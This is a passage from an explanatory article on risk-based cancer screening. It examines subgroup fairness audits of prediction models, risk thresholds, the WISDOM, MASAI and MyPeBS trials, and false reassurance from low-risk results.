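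Each result should come with its confidence interval, and a reviewer should not treat "no significant difference" as proof of equality. Conahan, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, built a lung screening model to equalise sensitivity between Black and White smokers. In testing, the average gap was 0.34 percentage points (p = 0.07), and they called the model unbiased. A simpler model had a statistically significant gap of 0.81 points. The more useful finding is that both gaps are much smaller than the 6.7-point gap under the US rule. But the half of the trial used for training included only about 85 Black participants with lung cancer. If the test half was similar, one more missed cancer would change Black participants' sensitivity by more than a percentage point, so the data can't distinguish a gap of 0.3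 points from one of several points.

It is better to decide in advance how large a gap in error rates between groups would be acceptable, say five percentage points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A small study will usually fail this test, and should, because its interval is too wide to rule out a larger gap.

### Groups within groups

A model can look fair when each characteristic is tested separately and still perform poorly for people with a particular combination of two. Suppose each of the four groups below has 100 cancers.

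| Sensitivity | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| White | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Both races | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Separate audits by race and by sex can both show no gap even when a model misses 60% of the cancers in Black women. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering. Conahan and colleagues designed their method partly to prevent it, and they tried balancing the training data by race and sex together. But the version they selected balanced the data by race alone, and their main result compares Black and White smokers without separating men from women.

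Dividing people into smaller groups quickly leaves too few cancers in each. Four ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands make 24 combinations, so an audit requiring 200 cancers in each would need 4,800, evenly spread. A sensible audit would test a few combinations where there is reason to suspect a problem, then explore the rest and confirm any apparent problems in new data.

### When a group is too small

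Most developers of lung cancer risk models have not done the basic checks. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) describes a review of 91 new tools published between January 2020 and January 2026. Fewer than half had undergone robust validation outside the population that produced them. Calibration had been checked in an outside population for only three of the 26 tools that choose whom to screen without using biomarkers, and for five of the 35 that classify nodules. Without checking that a model's estimates are right on average in a new population, nobody can know whether they are right for each group within it. The reviewers considered none of the 91 ready for clinical use. In their preprint, *Risk prediction for lung cancer screening*, they urged researchers to improve existing models before building more.

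Pooling studies is the best way to deal with small samples. Feng's team combined 12 cohorts, but Asian participants made up only 1% of the total. A new validation study can deliberately recruit more people from small groups. Gaur and colleagues suggest enlarging the training data by altering and reusing the 28 available scans from Black participants. This may improve a model, but it doesn't help test whether errors fall equally across groups, because it adds no new patients.

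Merging small groups into a category such as "other" narrows the confidence interval, but the merged category isn't a real population. Statisticians can instead use partial pooling, which pulls a small group's result towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has fewer cancers. If a model flags 3 of 10 cancers in one group and 60% of cancers overall, the adjusted estimate for that group might be 50%. This makes the estimate less sensitive to chance, but it assumes that the small group broadly resembles the others, which is what the audit is meant to test.

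If the interval remains too wide, the report should describe the model as untested in that group, give the interval, and state how many more cancers are needed for a useful estimate. The programme must then decide whether to use the model in that group in the meantime. Withholding it avoids unknown errors but also denies the group any benefit. A safer compromise is to let people in the group qualify through either the model or the existing rule, so that nobody loses a place because of an untested estimate. This means more scans and more false alarms, so the programme should set a date to review the decision and keep collecting outcomes after launch.

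## Setting the risk threshold and deciding what low-risk people are offered

Even when a model is equally accurate for every group, a programme still has to choose the risk at which screening starts. That choice is a judgement about how to balance some people's late-found cancers against other people's false alarms and unnecessary treatment, and against the cost to the health service. A 3% threshold implies that finding one cancer is worth the burden of screening about 33 people. Someone who worried less about false alarms, or had more scanners, could reasonably choose 2%.

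The programme also has to decide what to offer people below the threshold. They might start screening later, be screened less often or get no screening, and these options carry very different risks.

### Deaths prevented and harmless cancers found

The UK invites women for a mammogram every three years from the age of 50. In *Cost-effectiveness and Benefit-to-Harm Ratio of Risk-Stratified Screening for Breast Cancer*, Pashayan, Morris and colleagues (2018) simulated 364,500 women from age 50 to 85 to see what would happen if the programme estimated everyone's risk at 50 and offered mammograms only to those above a threshold. The table gives results per 10,000 women, starting from the paper's estimate that screening everyone prevents 52 deaths.

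| Women screened | Ten-year risk at the threshold | Breast cancer deaths | Deaths prevented | Overdiagnosed cancers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No threshold | 239 | 52 | 105 | £5.63m |
| Top 90% | 0.99% | 241 | 50 | 98 | £5.98m |
| Top 75% | 1.48% | 244 | 47 | 85 | £5.73m |
| Top 68% | 1.69% | 246 | 45 | 77 | £5.61m |
| Top 38% | 2.81% | 257 | 34 | 40 | £5.19m |
| Top 30% | 3.24% | 262 | 29 | 30 | £5.10m |

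Leaving out the 3,200 women at lowest risk causes 7 more deaths and avoids 28 overdiagnosed cancers. About one in 460 of those women dies because she missed screening, and about one in 110 avoids an overdiagnosis. Leaving out the next 3,800 women causes 16 more deaths and avoids 47 more overdiagnoses, so the number of overdiagnoses avoided per additional death falls from four to about three. Some people would accept both trade-offs and others would accept neither. In AuntMinnie's *Would risk-based breast screening be more cost-effective?*, Pashayan said that "there is value judgment in defining the low-risk group".

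The way researchers express the loss can affect how acceptable it seems. The paper reports that screening only the top 30% would avert 9.6% fewer breast cancer deaths. That figure is the 23 extra deaths as a share of all 239 deaths under the current programme. As a share of the 52 deaths that screening prevents, the loss is 44%.

Economists usually combine benefits and harms into quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. NICE generally regards £20,000 per QALY as good value. At that threshold, screening the top 30% came out as the best option, with a 72% probability of being cost-effective. Screening the top 90% cost more than screening everyone, because assessing 10,000 women costs more than the programme saves by not screening 1,000 of them. To save money, a programme needs a fairly large low-risk group, which means including women whose risk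 isn't especially low.

The QALY gains in this paper warrant some caution because its table shows about 450 more QALYs per 10,000 women for every risk-based option than for age-based screening, while its results for the whole cohort imply a gain of only about two. The model also assumes that overdiagnosis is equally likely at every level of risk, but in prostate cancer it is more common in men at low genetic risk. If the same is true of breast cancer, excluding low-risk women would avoid more overdiagnosis than the table suggests.

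### Less screening or none

Mital and Nguyen (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of using artificial intelligence versus polygenic risk score*, modelled a temporary gap in screening for lower-risk women. They simulated 100,000 white American women who each have a mammogram at 40, which AI software reads to estimate their future risk. Those with at least 1.1 times the average risk have yearly mammograms in their forties, and the rest wait until 50 for their next one. From 50, women have a mammogram every two years, or every year if they have a family history.

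| Per 100,000 women, over a lifetime | Breast cancer deaths | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No screening at any age | 3,367 | 0 |
| AI, with no screening in their forties for low-risk women | 2,956 | 141,339 |
| AI, with screening every two years in their forties for low-risk women | 2,903 | 180,163 |
| Yearly screening for everyone from 40 | 2,778 | 290,325 |

If low-risk women skip screening in their forties instead of attending every two years, 53 more women die and there are about 38,800 fewer false alarms, or roughly 730 fewer for each additional death. Mital and Nguyen found that skipping was the most cost-effective strategy, at $23,755 per QALY compared with never screening anyone.

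The difference of 53 deaths is uncertain. In the same simulation, selection by AI led to 20 more deaths than selection by polygenic score, even though the AI identified slightly more of the high-risk women. Chance variation between simulated women probably explains that result, and it could also affect the difference of 53. The low-risk label is also unreliable. With an AUROC of 0.71, the AI correctly classified only 57% of the women at raised risk. More than a quarter of the women it would excuse from screening were, by calculation, really above the threshold.

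Low-risk women could instead have fewer mammograms while high-risk women have more. Awesome Capital's *Risk-Based Breast Cancer Screening Nears a Turning Point* (2026), a repost of a Medscape article, describes a study by Oguzhan Alagoz of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and his colleagues that compared 47 risk-based schedules with the US recommendation of a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74. Nine prevented at least as many deaths with fewer false alarms. In one of these, low-risk women start at 55, while high-risk women start at 40 and switch to yearly mammograms at 50. It prevented 7.2 deaths per 1,000 women, compared with 6.8 under the US recommendation, and caused 13% fewer false alarms.

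Hill, Roadevin and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of AI for Risk-Stratified Breast Cancer Screening*, modelled a similar exchange for the UK using Mirai, an AI model that estimates risk from each mammogram. Women with a three-year risk of 1.22% or less would return after six years, and those at 2.57% or more after one year. Among 174,523 women, this schedule prevented 834 more deaths than the current programme. The average number of mammograms per woman fell from 4.68 to 3.22, and the health service saved about £61 per woman. A schedule with a maximum gap of four years prevented 899 deaths, partly because more women qualified for yearly screening, but it needed a third more mammograms and saved no money.

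These results look better than Pashayan's because the programmes give high-risk women extra screening as well as reducing it for others. But the results rely on assumptions about the effect of each added or removed mammogram. Pashayan and colleagues did not model tailored intervals, partly because nobody knew whether the period in which screening can detect a tumour varies with a woman's risk. If low-risk women's tumours grew as fast as other women's, a six-year gap would give them twice as long to spread between screens.

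Most economic models support risk-based screening, but not all show that it saves money. *Risk stratification in breast screening workshop* reports another model that Hill presented, in which all eight risk-based schedules gained QALYs but cost more than the current UK programme. In the review *Can polygenic risk scores contribute to cost-effective cancer screening?*, 8 of 10 studies supported using polygenic scores, but the reviewers found no robust evidence on what such a programme would cost or how differences in ancestry would affect it.

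### What WISDOM tested

The American WISDOM trial was the first large randomised test of risk-based breast screening. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, by Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, reported its results in JAMA in December 2025. The researchers assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74, from all 50 states, to either yearly mammograms or a schedule based on their risk. Everything except the medical care took place online.

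For the 14,212 women in the risk-based arm, the researchers combined an established questionnaire model with breast density, a polygenic score and tests of nine genes. They then placed the women in four groups.

| Group | Main criteria | Recommended screening | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Five-year risk of 6% or more, or a high-risk variant in a gene such as BRCA1 | Mammogram and MRI scan in turn, every six months | 291 (2%) |
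| Elevated | Top 2.5% of risk for their age, or certain other risk factors | Mammogram every year | 1,121 (8%) |
| Average | Other women aged 50 or over, and those in their forties with a five-year risk of 1.3% or more | Mammogram every two years | 8,796 (63%) |
| Lowest | Mainly women in their forties with a five-year risk below 1.3% | None until 50, or until their risk reaches 1.3% | 3,716 (27%) |

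The researchers assigned another 288 women to none of the four groups, citing low risk, older age and serious illness. The 1.3% threshold is close to the average risk at 50, since Pashayan's British figure of 2.85% over ten years is about 1.4% over five. So a woman in her forties starts screening when her risk is roughly that of an average 50-year-old. The researchers updated each woman's risk estimate from yearly questionnaires, so she could move between groups.

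The main safety measure was the number of cancers diagnosed at stage IIB or later. A stage IIB tumour is usually either larger than 5 cm, or between 2 and 5 cm with some spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers also hoped that risk-based screening would reduce biopsies. Half of the women had at least 5.1 years of follow-up.

| | Risk-based | Yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14,212 | 14,160 |
| Cancers at stage IIB or later | 21 | 31 |
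| Rate per 100,000 woman-years | 30.0 | 48.0 |
| All breast cancers, including non-invasive ones | 260 | 263 |
| Cancers found because of symptoms | 32 | 25 |
| Biopsies | 1,029 | 943 |
| Mammograms per 100 woman-years | 43 | 47 |
| MRI scans | 891 | 589 |

(The published cancer rates are slightly higher than a simple division would give, because the researchers weighted the data to allow for differences in follow-up.)

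Risk-based screening did not reduce biopsies. The biopsy rate was higher in the risk-based arm, although the difference could be due to chance, and some news reports swapped the two arms' figures. Biopsies did become more concentrated among women at high risk, with 6,647 per 100,000 woman-years in the highest-risk group and 981 in the lowest.

### A margin larger than the control rate

WISDOM was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new approach is worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the margin. The investigators chose a margin of 50 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 woman-years, or one for every 2,000 women followed for a year. The rate of advanced cancers was 18.0 per 100,000 woman-years lower with risk-based screening, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 40.2 lower to 4.1 higher. Because 4.1 is below 50, risk-based screening met the trial's criterion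 for non-inferiority.

This result does not show that risk-based screening prevents advanced cancer, because the interval includes zero and the p-value for a difference was 0.11. However, *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025), the announcement from the lead investigator's university, says that the approach can lower the chance of more advanced cancers. The arms were almost equal, with 41 and 43 cases, on a broader measure that also counted earlier cancers found through symptoms.

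The margin was so generous that the rate in the risk-based arm could have been nearly 98, about twice the yearly arm's 48, without exceeding it, and few women would call that equally safe. The margin probably looked stricter when the trial was planned. A rough calculation from the trial's intended size and statistical power suggests that the investigators expected about 95 advanced cancers per 100,000 woman-years in each arm, so 50 more would have been an increase of about half.

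WISDOM would also have met a much stricter margin of 20%, or 9.6 extra cancers, because the upper limit of 4.1 is only about 9% of the control rate. The two arms had very similar screening, which is the more serious problem.

### When both arms get similar screening

In the first years, 45% to 60% of women followed their recommended schedule, depending on their group. Later, only 20% to 30% did. Poor adherence usually makes a new treatment look less effective than it is, but in a non-inferiority trial it can make a harmful change look safe, because two groups that receive the same care will have similar results.

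Based on the group sizes, if everyone had followed the recommendations, the risk-based arm would have had about 42 mammograms per 100 woman-years and the yearly arm 100, a gap of 58. The recorded gap was 4, and women in both arms had a mammogram a little less than once every two years on average.

If perfect adherence would have caused 40 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 woman-years, and the harm shrank in proportion to the gap in mammograms, the trial would have shown fewer than three extra, which is within its confidence interval. This estimate is rough because women could change groups, many stopped returning questionnaires, and the gap may have been wider among those in their forties. But it shows why a reassuring average can't establish that skipping screening is safe.

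In OncLive's *Dr Esserman on Results of the WISDOM 1.0 Breast Cancer Screening Study* (2026), Esserman said that risk-based screening did not increase the risk of stage IIB cancers in any group. The trial can't really test this for the lowest-risk group, because women in the yearly screening arm had no genetic testing and so researchers had no exactly matching low-risk group for comparison. Extra MRI scans for high-risk women could also have prevented some advanced cancers and hidden an increase among women who had less screening.

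### The argument over the results

In an accompanying editorial, Nancy Baxter and Kelly-Anne Phillips accepted that the trial raised confidence that risk-based screening is safe and feasible, but thought its effectiveness remained uncertain. According to medwireNews' *Risk-based breast cancer screening noninferior to annual mammograms*, they warned that the similar screening in the two arms "may mask any potential benefit or harm". They also noted that only 4% of women at elevated risk took drugs to prevent breast cancer.

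The American College of Radiology, which urges women to start yearly mammograms at 40, was more hostile. Allegretto reports in *Study highlights risk-based breast cancer screening; ACR responds* that the College said the trial gave no adequate basis for changing policy. It objected to the poor adherence, slow recruitment and changes to the polygenic score during the trial. It also complained that the trial recorded only cancers at stage IIB or later, which a woman or her doctor can often feel. This last point is wrong, because the investigators reported every stage. When they included stage IIA, the risk-based arm had 57 cancers and the yearly arm had 74.

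The Society of Breast Imaging added that 40% of the women who enrolled had declined randomisation, which could make the rest unrepresentative. It also pointed out that most participants already had regular mammograms. In the trial's data, 85% had had one within the previous two years. Earlier screening would have found some of their slow-growing tumours, leaving fewer to become advanced during the trial. This makes it harder to generalise WISDOM's results to women who have never had a mammogram, who made up 6% of participants.

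The Society also thought that extra MRI scans might explain the lower number of advanced cancers. If so, the lower number is partly a benefit of risk-based screening, since the plan was to scan high-risk women more. But the investigators found that women at elevated risk also had more MRI scans than the trial recommended, probably because other guidelines advised them, and this makes the trial a poorer test of its own schedule.

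Esserman and colleagues accept that adherence was poor, which they blame on conflicting guidelines, public health messages and letters urging yearly mammograms. They also accept that the small number of advanced cancers makes chance more important. The team originally planned to randomise 65,000 women, and extended the trial to ten years to compensate for slow recruitment. Critics also questioned the use of self-reported cancers, but the researchers cite a check at the University of California's centres, where self-reports had identified 95% of diagnoses. Patient advocates had encouraged the team to let women who declined randomisation choose their type of screening, according to the trial's design paper, *WISDOM Randomized Trial Comparing Risk-Based Versus Annual Breast Cancer Screening*. Of the 18,031 women who chose, 89% preferred risk-based screening.

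The investigators gave some weight to finding no cancers at stage IIB or later in the highest-risk group. The 291 women in that group would have had about 19 invasive cancers over five years. In the risk-based arm as a whole, 21 of 204 invasive cancers were at stage IIB or later, so about two would be expected among those 19. Finding none is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

WISDOM shows that researchers can estimate risk for thousands of women remotely, and that the resulting risk groups have clearly different cancer rates. It is also good evidence that this version of risk-based screening, as American women actually used it, did not cause a large rise in advanced cancers. But it is weak evidence about women who follow advice to stop having mammograms.

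### Most cancers arise at ordinary risk

The investigators reported how often women in each group developed invasive cancer. Multiplying those rates by the size of each group at the start of the trial shows roughly how the cancers are distributed across the groups. The last two columns come from this calculation and are not trial results.

| Group | Women | Invasive cancers per 100,000 women a year | Expected cancers a year | Share of cancers |
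|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 291 | 1,279 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Elevated | 1,121 | 428 | 4.8 | 14% |
| Average | 8,796 | 233 | 20.5 | 58% |
| Lowest | 3,716 | 169 | 6.3 | 18% |

A woman in the highest group is more than seven times as likely to develop invasive cancer as one in the lowest. But the lowest group has almost thirteen times as many women, so more cancers occur there than in the highest group. The two lower groups together account for about three-quarters of all these cancers.

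Many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk, so a measure that helps a population a great deal may offer little to most of the individuals who take part. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox. In a given year, a woman in WISDOM's lowest group has about a one in 590 chance of invasive breast cancer, so a mammogram that year is very unlikely to help her. But if none of the women in this group are screened, the programme loses the chance to find nearly a fifth of the cancers early.

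Despite the paradox, there is still a case for screening women differently according to risk, because a thousand mammograms will find more cancers in the highest-risk group than in the lowest. But a small harm to low-risk women can cancel out a substantial benefit to high-risk women. Suppose that a new schedule delays diagnosis of 5% of the cancers in the two lower-risk groups long enough for them to become advanced. To compensate, extra screening would have to prevent about 16% of the cancers in the two higher-risk groups from becoming advanced.

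The same pattern appears in PROCAS, a University of Manchester study of women in the NHS breast screening programme. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS trial* reports the number of cancers in each group over about four years.

| Estimated risk | Women | Cancers | Share who developed cancer | Share of all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,280 | 29 | 2.3% | 4% |
| Above average | 14,720 | 267 | 1.8% | 40% |
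| Average or below | 36,748 | 371 | 1.0% | 56% |

Only 45 of the 371 cancers in the bottom row had spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers concluded that a mammogram every three years was enough for this group, about 70% of the women, but that the other 30% should be screened more often. This supports adding screening for women at higher risk. It is weaker evidence for reducing screening, because the women in the bottom row already had mammograms every three years.

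Only ten of the women at particularly low risk developed cancer, a rate of 0.3%, which implies a group of about 3,300, or about 6% of participants. These women have the strongest case for less screening, but Pashayan's model suggests that excusing so few women from screening would not save enough to cover the cost of assessing everyone.

### What WISDOM can't show about Black women

In WISDOM, 77% of participants were non-Hispanic White, about 6% were Black and 4% were Asian, and 77% had a college degree. If advanced cancers had occurred at the same rate in every group, about three of the 52 would have been in Black women and about two in Asian women, split between two arms. If Black women had twice the rate of other women, in line with other US data on advanced breast cancer, they would have had about six. Neither three nor six cases would be enough to tell whether risk-based screening is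 safe for Black women.

If the model underestimated Black women's risk by a quarter, the programme would tell a 45-year-old Black woman with a true five-year risk of 1.7% to wait until 50. In an editorial on Alagoz's study, Lydia Pace and Marybeth Hans wrote that risk calculators must perform equally well across racial and ethnic groups, noting that breast cancer mortality is already 40% higher among Black women than among White women.

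The follow-up trial, WISDOM 2, aims to enrol 50,000 women from the age of 30, including at least 10,000 Black women. It will use newer genetic scores, some of which predict breast cancer in Black women or triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type. At the rate in WISDOM's yearly arm, 10,000 Black women followed for five years would have about 24 advanced cancers, or 48 at twice that rate. Both numbers are much larger than three, but still small for comparing two schedules.

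### One reader instead of two

A programme can reduce the work of screening low-risk people without cancelling their appointments. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI software scored each mammogram for signs of cancer, then sent lower-scored ones to one radiologist and higher-scored ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for them to check. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary double reading in almost 106,000 women.

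| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result narrowly met the trial's 20% margin but doesn't prove a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) treats the 12% as an established effect. The clearer gains were higher sensitivity and, in an earlier analysis, a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can tell from the trial whether the software sent too many mammograms from some groups to a single reader.

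The MASAI trial gives little support for skipping screening, even though both approaches direct effort away from people with low scores. Every woman still had a mammogram, which the software and at least one radiologist examined. The AI score concerned cancer that might already be visible in the image, not cancer that might develop over the next five years.

Suppose 10,000 women with low scores have 10 cancers that a mammogram could reveal. Two radiologists reading each mammogram might find eight of them, and one radiologist might find seven. Using one reader would then delay one diagnosis, while cancelling the mammograms would delay all eight. A programme that wants to save money can therefore start by using one reader for low-risk people, then test longer intervals between mammograms, before it considers offering them no screening.

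### The European trial to come

The next major evidence should come from MyPeBS, a trial in Belgium, France, Israel, Italy, Spain and the UK. CORDIS's *International Randomized Study Comparing personalized, Risk-Stratified to Standard Breast Cancer Screening* describes the design, in which women aged 40 to 70 receive either the standard screening in their area or a personal schedule, with more screening at higher risk and less at lower risk. By August 2023 the trial had recruited 53,143 women, almost twice as many as WISDOM randomised, although the original aim was 85,000.

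MyPeBS will compare rates of cancer at stage II or later after four years, which should give it more cases than WISDOM, which uses a stricter definition. Its comparison group follows ordinary European practice, typically a mammogram every two or three years from about age 50. This makes the trial more relevant to European programmes, but for some women the planned screening may differ little between the two arms. As in WISDOM, the result will also depend on whether women in the two arms actually have different screening.

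Esserman and colleagues expect MyPeBS to report in 2027, although the Medscape article gives early 2028. The two teams plan to pool their data, which would make it easier to study the women who had the least screening.

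## Telling people they are at low risk

Offering low-risk women fewer mammograms works only if they understand their risk score. A woman who takes a low score as a guarantee that she won't get cancer may ignore a lump, while one who distrusts it may book a mammogram anyway. Much of the relevant research is about clear scans and negative tests, which are only partly comparable to a low risk score.

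### Correct scores and mistaken beliefs

Of 1,000 women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is accurately estimated at 1%, about ten will get it within five years. These women are false negatives even though their risk estimates were right.

False reassurance means believing one is safer than one is. One of the ten women who develop cancer may not be falsely reassured, because she always knew she could get it and sees her doctor on the day she finds a lump. One of the other 990 may be falsely reassured even though she stays healthy, if she decides that she can't get cancer and stops noticing changes in her breasts.

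An estimate that is too low also falsely reassures even a woman who understands it perfectly. Clearer letters can't fix this, so the programme has to correct the model.

Reassurance from an accurate score is a benefit. BC-Predict, a study in England's breast screening programme, gave women an estimate of their ten-year risk after a routine mammogram. McWilliams, Woof and colleagues (2021), in *Extending screening intervals for women at low risk of breast cancer*, interviewed 23 women whose estimate was below 2%, which BC-Predict classed as low. Most felt relieved. One felt more comfortable taking hormone replacement therapy, which can raise the risk of breast cancer. Her reasoning was sound if her estimate was right, since a drug that raises risk by a quarter adds 0.25 percentage points to a 1% risk but 1 point to a 4% risk.

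### Reading "low" as "none"

People told they are at low risk may take this to mean they have no risk. Staff who delivered BC-Predict raised this concern in *Introducing a low-risk breast screening pathway into the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, which also cites a study of carrier testing for cystic fibrosis. Three years after testing negative, half of the people in that study wrongly thought they had no chance of being a carrier.

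Women in the breast screening studies mostly understood that low risk does not mean no risk. Many of the 23 English women McWilliams and colleagues interviewed said they could still get breast cancer, and Danish women in *Attitudes towards risk stratified breast cancer screening* also made this distinction. But at least 17 of the English women had a degree, and their interviews took place within about eight months of the result. Many had already forgotten exactly what their letter said. They might have answered less accurately after three years, as the people tested for cystic fibrosis did.

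In *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, Cooper, Harvie and French (2017) reviewed nine studies that compared people who had a negative screening result with unscreened people. Across 55 measures of perceived risk, worry, health habits and self-rated health, the differences were typically small and few were statistically significant. They concluded that false reassurance should not count as a significant harm of screening. That conclusion is too strong, because many of the studies were at high risk of bias and the review did not cover how people respond to symptoms.

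### Explaining away a symptom

Delay in reporting a symptom is potentially the most serious effect, since it can allow a cancer to spread. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who had seen a doctor about a symptom and received an all-clear. Some later assumed that new or returning symptoms came from the same harmless condition. In a survey of 3,005 Australian women with breast symptoms, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a lump was having already seen a doctor about it, which 15.7% gave as their reason. Of 155 people with head and neck cancer whose doctors had initially found nothing, half waited more than three weeks before going back and a tenth waited more than four months.

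Reassurance explains only part of the delay. Other patients delayed because a doctor had dismissed them and they feared looking foolish. The evidence is also weak. Of the 19 studies, 14 relied on interviews, and most were retrospective studies of people diagnosed with cancer, with no comparison group. In one study, bowel cancer took 10.2 months to diagnose when doctors had first diagnosed something else, compared with 2.4 months otherwise. Much of that gap could be due to the first doctor's mistake, or to cancers that were harder to recognise, rather than to reassurance.

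Renzi and colleagues excluded screening. A doctor's all-clear about a particular lump is probably more reassuring than a score from a questionnaire, so a low score may be less dangerous than their findings suggest.

*The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (Barnett, Weller and colleagues, 2018) covers a closer equivalent, reporting interviews with 26 people in Scotland and England who developed bowel cancer within two years of a negative stool test. Many had not suspected cancer when their symptoms began, so they never thought about the test. Others remembered it, and some said it had led them to play down their symptoms and wait. Holidays, caring for a spouse and a general reluctance to see doctors also contributed to delays, and the researchers found no strong sign that the test result was the main cause. Without a comparison group, they could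 not tell how long these people would have waited without the test.

To measure the effect of a low risk score, researchers would need to compare women with low scores to similar women without scores on how long they wait to see a doctor after noticing a symptom. WISDOM's main results include the number of cancers found through symptoms but not this delay. Measuring it would take a large study. Suppose 10,000 women each have a 1% five-year risk of cancer, 60 of the 100 who get it notice it themselves, and a low score makes one in ten of those 60 wait three months longer. Six diagnoses would be delayed, and a study of a few hundred women would probably include none of them.

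### Skipping later invitations

People who think they are safe may stop attending screening. Most of the women McWilliams and colleagues interviewed intended to continue, but people do not always act on their intentions.

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) pooled two randomised trials that measured actual attendance, one at bowel screening and the other at a diabetes prevention course, with 891 participants in total. Learning about their genetic risk made no clear difference to whether people attended. Attendance also didn't clearly differ between people who learned that they carried a risky variant and those who learned that they didn't. Both trials had a low risk of bias, but no one in either trial was advised to have less screening.

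BC-Predict's protocol, *What are the benefits and harms of risk stratified screening*, includes a sub-study in which researchers tell women with a ten-year risk below 1.5% that waiting five years for their next mammogram may give them a better balance of benefit and harm. Six months later, they ask the women whether they intend to go to their usual three-year appointment. If fewer women intend to go, the advice would have worked. It would be a harm only if they also ignored the invitation after five years, so a programme needs to follow attendance at that later appointment.

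### Relaxing healthy habits

Smokers who are told they are at low risk may feel less need to quit. Hollands and colleagues reviewed 18 trials of genetic risk information about diseases including cancer, diabetes and heart disease, and found no significant effect on smoking, diet or physical activity. The odds of quitting smoking among people given this information were 0.92 times those in the comparison group (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35).

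These averages combine people who received good and bad news, so opposite reactions could cancel out. The reviewers compared the two groups where they could. The odds of quitting were 1.26 times as high among people who learned they had a risky variant as among those who learned they didn't (interval 0.81 to 1.97), so the data are compatible with no difference or a moderate one in either direction. Only four of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias.

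Lung screening is a harder test, because smokers could take a clear scan as permission to go on smoking. Brain, Carter and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of low-dose CT screening on smoking cessation among high-risk participants*, followed smokers in a British trial for up to two years. The last column assumes that everyone who didn't reply was still smoking.

| Group | Replied | Quit, among those who replied | Quit, among everyone |
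|---|---|---|---|
| Not scanned | 377 of 775 | 21% | 10% |
| Clear scan | 212 of 338 | 15% | 9% |
| Scan that needed follow-up | 275 of 409 | 30% | 20% |

Brain and colleagues concluded that screening doesn't falsely reassure smokers. As a group, people who had scans quit at least as often as those who didn't. But among those who replied, the adjusted odds of quitting for people with clear scans were 0.65 times those for people without scans (interval 0.41 to 1.04). The gap almost disappears in the last column, partly because people who didn't reply count as smokers, and people without scans were less likely to reply. The results don't rule out some false reassurance after a clear scan.

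More recent evidence doesn't settle the question. Katsampouris, Bhamani and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Low-Dose Computed Tomography Findings on Cigarette Smoking Cessation*, found that 12.6% of 5,135 London smokers had quit a year after a scan. The odds of quitting were 1.55 times as high after an urgent finding as after a scan with nothing to act on. Without an unscreened group, we can't tell whether urgent findings encouraged people to quit or reassuring results made them less likely to. In a rural Chinese cohort (*The impact of low‐dose CT on smoking behavior*), non-smokers with a negative scan were more likely to take up smoking, though other differences between the groups could explain this.

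Any effect of a low-risk result on people's habits is probably small on average. A programme can guard against it cheaply by offering help with quitting to every smoker, including those with clear scans or low scores.

### When the doctor sees the score

A low score in the medical record could also influence the patient's doctor. The evidence is indirect, but in the review by Renzi and colleagues, some doctors attributed new symptoms to an earlier benign diagnosis. With testicular cancer, delays by patients and doctors lasted up to a year.

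A low score is a poor reason to put off investigating a symptom. Suppose a woman receives a letter putting her risk of developing cancer over the next five years at 1%, and she then finds a lump. The 1% no longer applies to her, because it was an estimate for women without symptoms. Suppose also that 8% of women who see a doctor about a new lump have cancer. Even if her low score halved that figure, she would have a 4% chance of having cancer now.

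A low risk score is also much weaker evidence against cancer than the negative tests doctors are used to. Bradley, Nicholson and Funston (2021), in *Interpreting negative test results when assessing cancer risk in general practice*, give the sensitivity of FIT for bowel cancer as 91% and of a chest X-ray for lung cancer as 75%. According to the University of Cambridge's figures for BOADICEA, the 73.5% of women under 50 whom the full model would not refer have 65.2% of the age group's cancers over the next ten years. Their average risk is therefore 0.89 times that of all women under 50, a difference that should hardly change a doctor's judgement.

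AI models that read mammograms can also cause confusion, because one image can produce two results. A radiologist reports whether cancer is visible now, and the software estimates the chance of cancer in the future. A suspicious mammogram needs investigation even if the risk score is low. The patient's record should keep the two results separate and state next to the score that it doesn't apply to anyone with symptoms.

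### Having more screening than advised

In WISDOM, many women assigned a mammogram every two years, or none for the time being, had more screening than the researchers advised, the opposite of what critics of low scores fear. Esserman and colleagues write that both women and health professionals were reluctant to screen less. Yet most of the women who chose their own type of screening had picked the risk-based version. They chose it before they knew their results, when it might still have meant extra scans for them.

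Some staff expected a low-risk result to unsettle women. In *What are the views of three key stakeholder groups*, a radiographer worried that women who had never thought about their risk would realise, when told it was low, that they had some. The low-risk women in that study seemed untroubled.

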